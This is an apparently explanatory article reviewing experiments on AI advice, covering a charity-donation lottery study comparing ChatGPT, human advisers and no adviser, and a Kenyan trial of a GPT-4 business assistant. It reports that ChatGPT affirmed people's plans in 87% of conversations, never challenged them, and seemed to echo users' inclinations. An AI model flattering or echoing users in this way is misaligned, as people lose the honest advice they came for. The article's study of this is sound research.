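| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the advice | 3.72 | 2.63 | – |
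| Adviser's words per conversation | 525 | 64.5 | – |
| Adviser affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| 95% interval for the donation | £21.9 to £29.7 | £24.5 to £32.2 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

The gap in rated quality was 0.89 standard deviations (*d* = 0.89). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the ChatGPT group would have rated their advice higher than a randomly chosen person from the human group about 74% of the time. Participants also found ChatGPT more rational, trustworthy and convincing.

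The human advisers were a weak baseline because they were strangers with no special knowledge of charities and wrote very little. Only 64% of the people they advised believed their adviser was human, although the researchers had promised not to deceive anyone. The main results were the same when the researchers included only those who believed it.

A language model judged whether advisers had affirmed the person's plan, using the method Cheng and colleagues developed for their study of sycophancy. Advisers could affirm a plan implicitly, for instance by giving advice that built on it. ChatGPT's longer replies gave it more chances to do this, so length may explain part of the gap. Human advisers openly challenged the plan in only 3% of conversations, and ChatGPT never did.

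Participants gave ChatGPT much better ratings, but its advice had no clear effect on donations. People advised by ChatGPT reported a slightly larger effect on their views than people advised by a human did, but their donations showed no matching difference. This is another reason to be careful with people's own reports of how advice influenced them.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

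None of the three average donations differed significantly from the others. But the data are too imprecise to support the stronger claim in the paper's title, that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour", meaning decisions with real money at stake.

People who talked to ChatGPT gave £4.6 less on average than people who got no advice. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more, so the result is compatible with no effect, but also with ChatGPT cutting donations by a third.

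A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about £8. If ChatGPT really lowered donations by £4, the trial would miss it about seven times in ten.

Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The donations were 2.4 times as likely if ChatGPT had no effect as under the alternative, which allowed for a range of effects. A reader who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should then be about 70% confident that there was no effect. For human advice compared with none, the factor in favor of no effect was 5.9, which would make the same reader about 86% confident.

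The null result on well-being is more informative because the interval for the difference between the advice and hobby groups at follow-up was narrow, from −0.07 to 0.04 standard deviations. GPT-4o's advice could still have been slightly better for well-being than a chat about hobbies, but a large advantage is very unlikely.

The donation groups also differed slightly in procedure. People with an adviser stated a provisional amount before the chat, while people without one went straight to their decision. Stating an amount first may make people stick to it, and within the advice groups the provisional amount did account for about two-thirds of the variation in final donations.

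### Twenty identical answers

Maier and colleagues also asked ChatGPT directly how it would divide the prize. In all 20 queries, it gave the entire £97 to charity. The answer was the same whether the prompt put it in the participant's position or the adviser's.

ChatGPT's recommendations were very different in the live conversations, where it suggested a sum 64% of the time, averaging £36.7. Human advisers suggested a sum half as often, but their average was almost the same, at £35.9.

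The conversations in which ChatGPT named no sum can't explain the gap. Even if it had recommended the full £97 in every one of them, its average would have been only about £58.

Someone who had tested the model with the direct question would have been confident but wrong about what it told users. Twenty identical answers out of 20 suggest that the model would answer that question the same way at least 86% of the time, but they can't show what happens when a person explains their plans, asks about the charity and replies to the model's answers.

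The researchers think ChatGPT adapted to the user's perspective. The human advisers came from the same population as the people they advised, so they probably had similar ideas about a reasonable donation, and ChatGPT could have picked up those ideas from the conversation. The instructions may also have drawn both kinds of adviser towards the middle, because they included an example in which someone keeps £50 and donates £47.

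It isn't clear which advice was better. A good adviser considers what a person can afford, so "Give it all away" is not much use to someone who needs the money. But if ChatGPT only recommended what the user was already inclined to do, its advice added little. A tester could tell these two possibilities apart by scripting three users in the same circumstances who plan to give £10, £50 and £90. If the recommended sum rose with the planned sum, the model would be echoing the user.

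Either a screenshot of the direct answer or an honest report of all 20 replies would have made ChatGPT look like an uncompromising altruist. Studies that try to measure a model's values by asking it moral questions one at a time have the same problem.

A bare question such as "Should a payroll clerk who dreads Mondays resign?" is therefore a poor test of the advice Ruth would get in a long conversation. She could instead talk to the chatbot as she normally would, then check whether its final recommendation had moved towards what she had said she wanted.

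### Business advice in Kenya

Donating is a decision, but it doesn't show whether the donor is better off. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring that in a trial of 640 small-business owners in Kenya, which ran from May to November 2023. Half the owners could ask an assistant for business advice through WhatsApp as often as they liked. The assistant ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

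The other half received links to business training guides. Earlier research suggested that hardly anyone would use these, and only one owner later mentioned them when describing changes to their business. The researchers gave them out so that both groups would receive something and feel similar pressure to report good results.

The outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profits. Sums of money are less subjective than ratings of well-being, but the owners still reported these figures themselves in surveys. The researchers surveyed everyone three times before giving out the assistant and four times in the two months or so afterwards.

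On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. The 2024 version of the paper puts the difference at 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But the researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median with those whose businesses had been doing worse, and the results for the two groups went in opposite directions. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, reports that the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while the stronger ones may have done over 15% better.

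The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. Their planned comparisons of men with women, and of frequent ChatGPT users with other owners, showed no clear differences.

The 2024 estimates were −0.09 standard deviations for the weaker half and +0.19 for the stronger half, which average to 0.05. The average alone would suggest that the assistant was harmless and not very useful. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article about the trial, the researchers warn that a mean can hide harm to particular groups. The similar donations in the lottery experiment could also hide opposite effects, if ChatGPT made some people more generous and others less so.

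### Similar advice, different results

Stronger and weaker owners differed in which suggestions they acted on. They sent similar numbers of messages, asked about similar subjects and received similar suggestions, about two dozen each on average, so the difference in how they fared did not seem to come from the advice itself.

Weaker owners were more likely to choose generic changes, such as discounts or advertising. Without the assistant, 41% of them mentioned one of these when they described recent changes to their businesses. The assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points but had no clear effect on how often stronger owners mentioned them. A shop that cuts its prices without selling more loses revenue. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their particular business. One rented out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and a car-wash owner began selling cold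 drinks to waiting customers.

This explanation is plausible but less certain than the results it explains. The researchers randomly assigned who got the assistant, but the owners chose which advice to follow, so the trial can't show that discounts caused the losses. In an earlier version of the paper, Otis and colleagues instead thought the weaker owners had done worse because they asked for help with harder problems.

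It is also unclear how many owners already used AI. According to the article, 80% had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool, but the appendix to the published paper lists 36% as using ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. If many owners in the control group kept using it, the trial partly compared the assistant with another version of itself and may have underestimated its effects.

Judges who read only the assistant's replies could have missed the problem, because advice such as "Offer a discount to attract new customers" sounds sensible. They would probably have given similar marks to the advice each group received. The researchers suggest giving the assistant more information about each business, such as its finances and competitors, so that it can leave out advice that doesn't fit. To find out whether this helps the weaker owners, they would need another trial that reports those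 owners' results separately.
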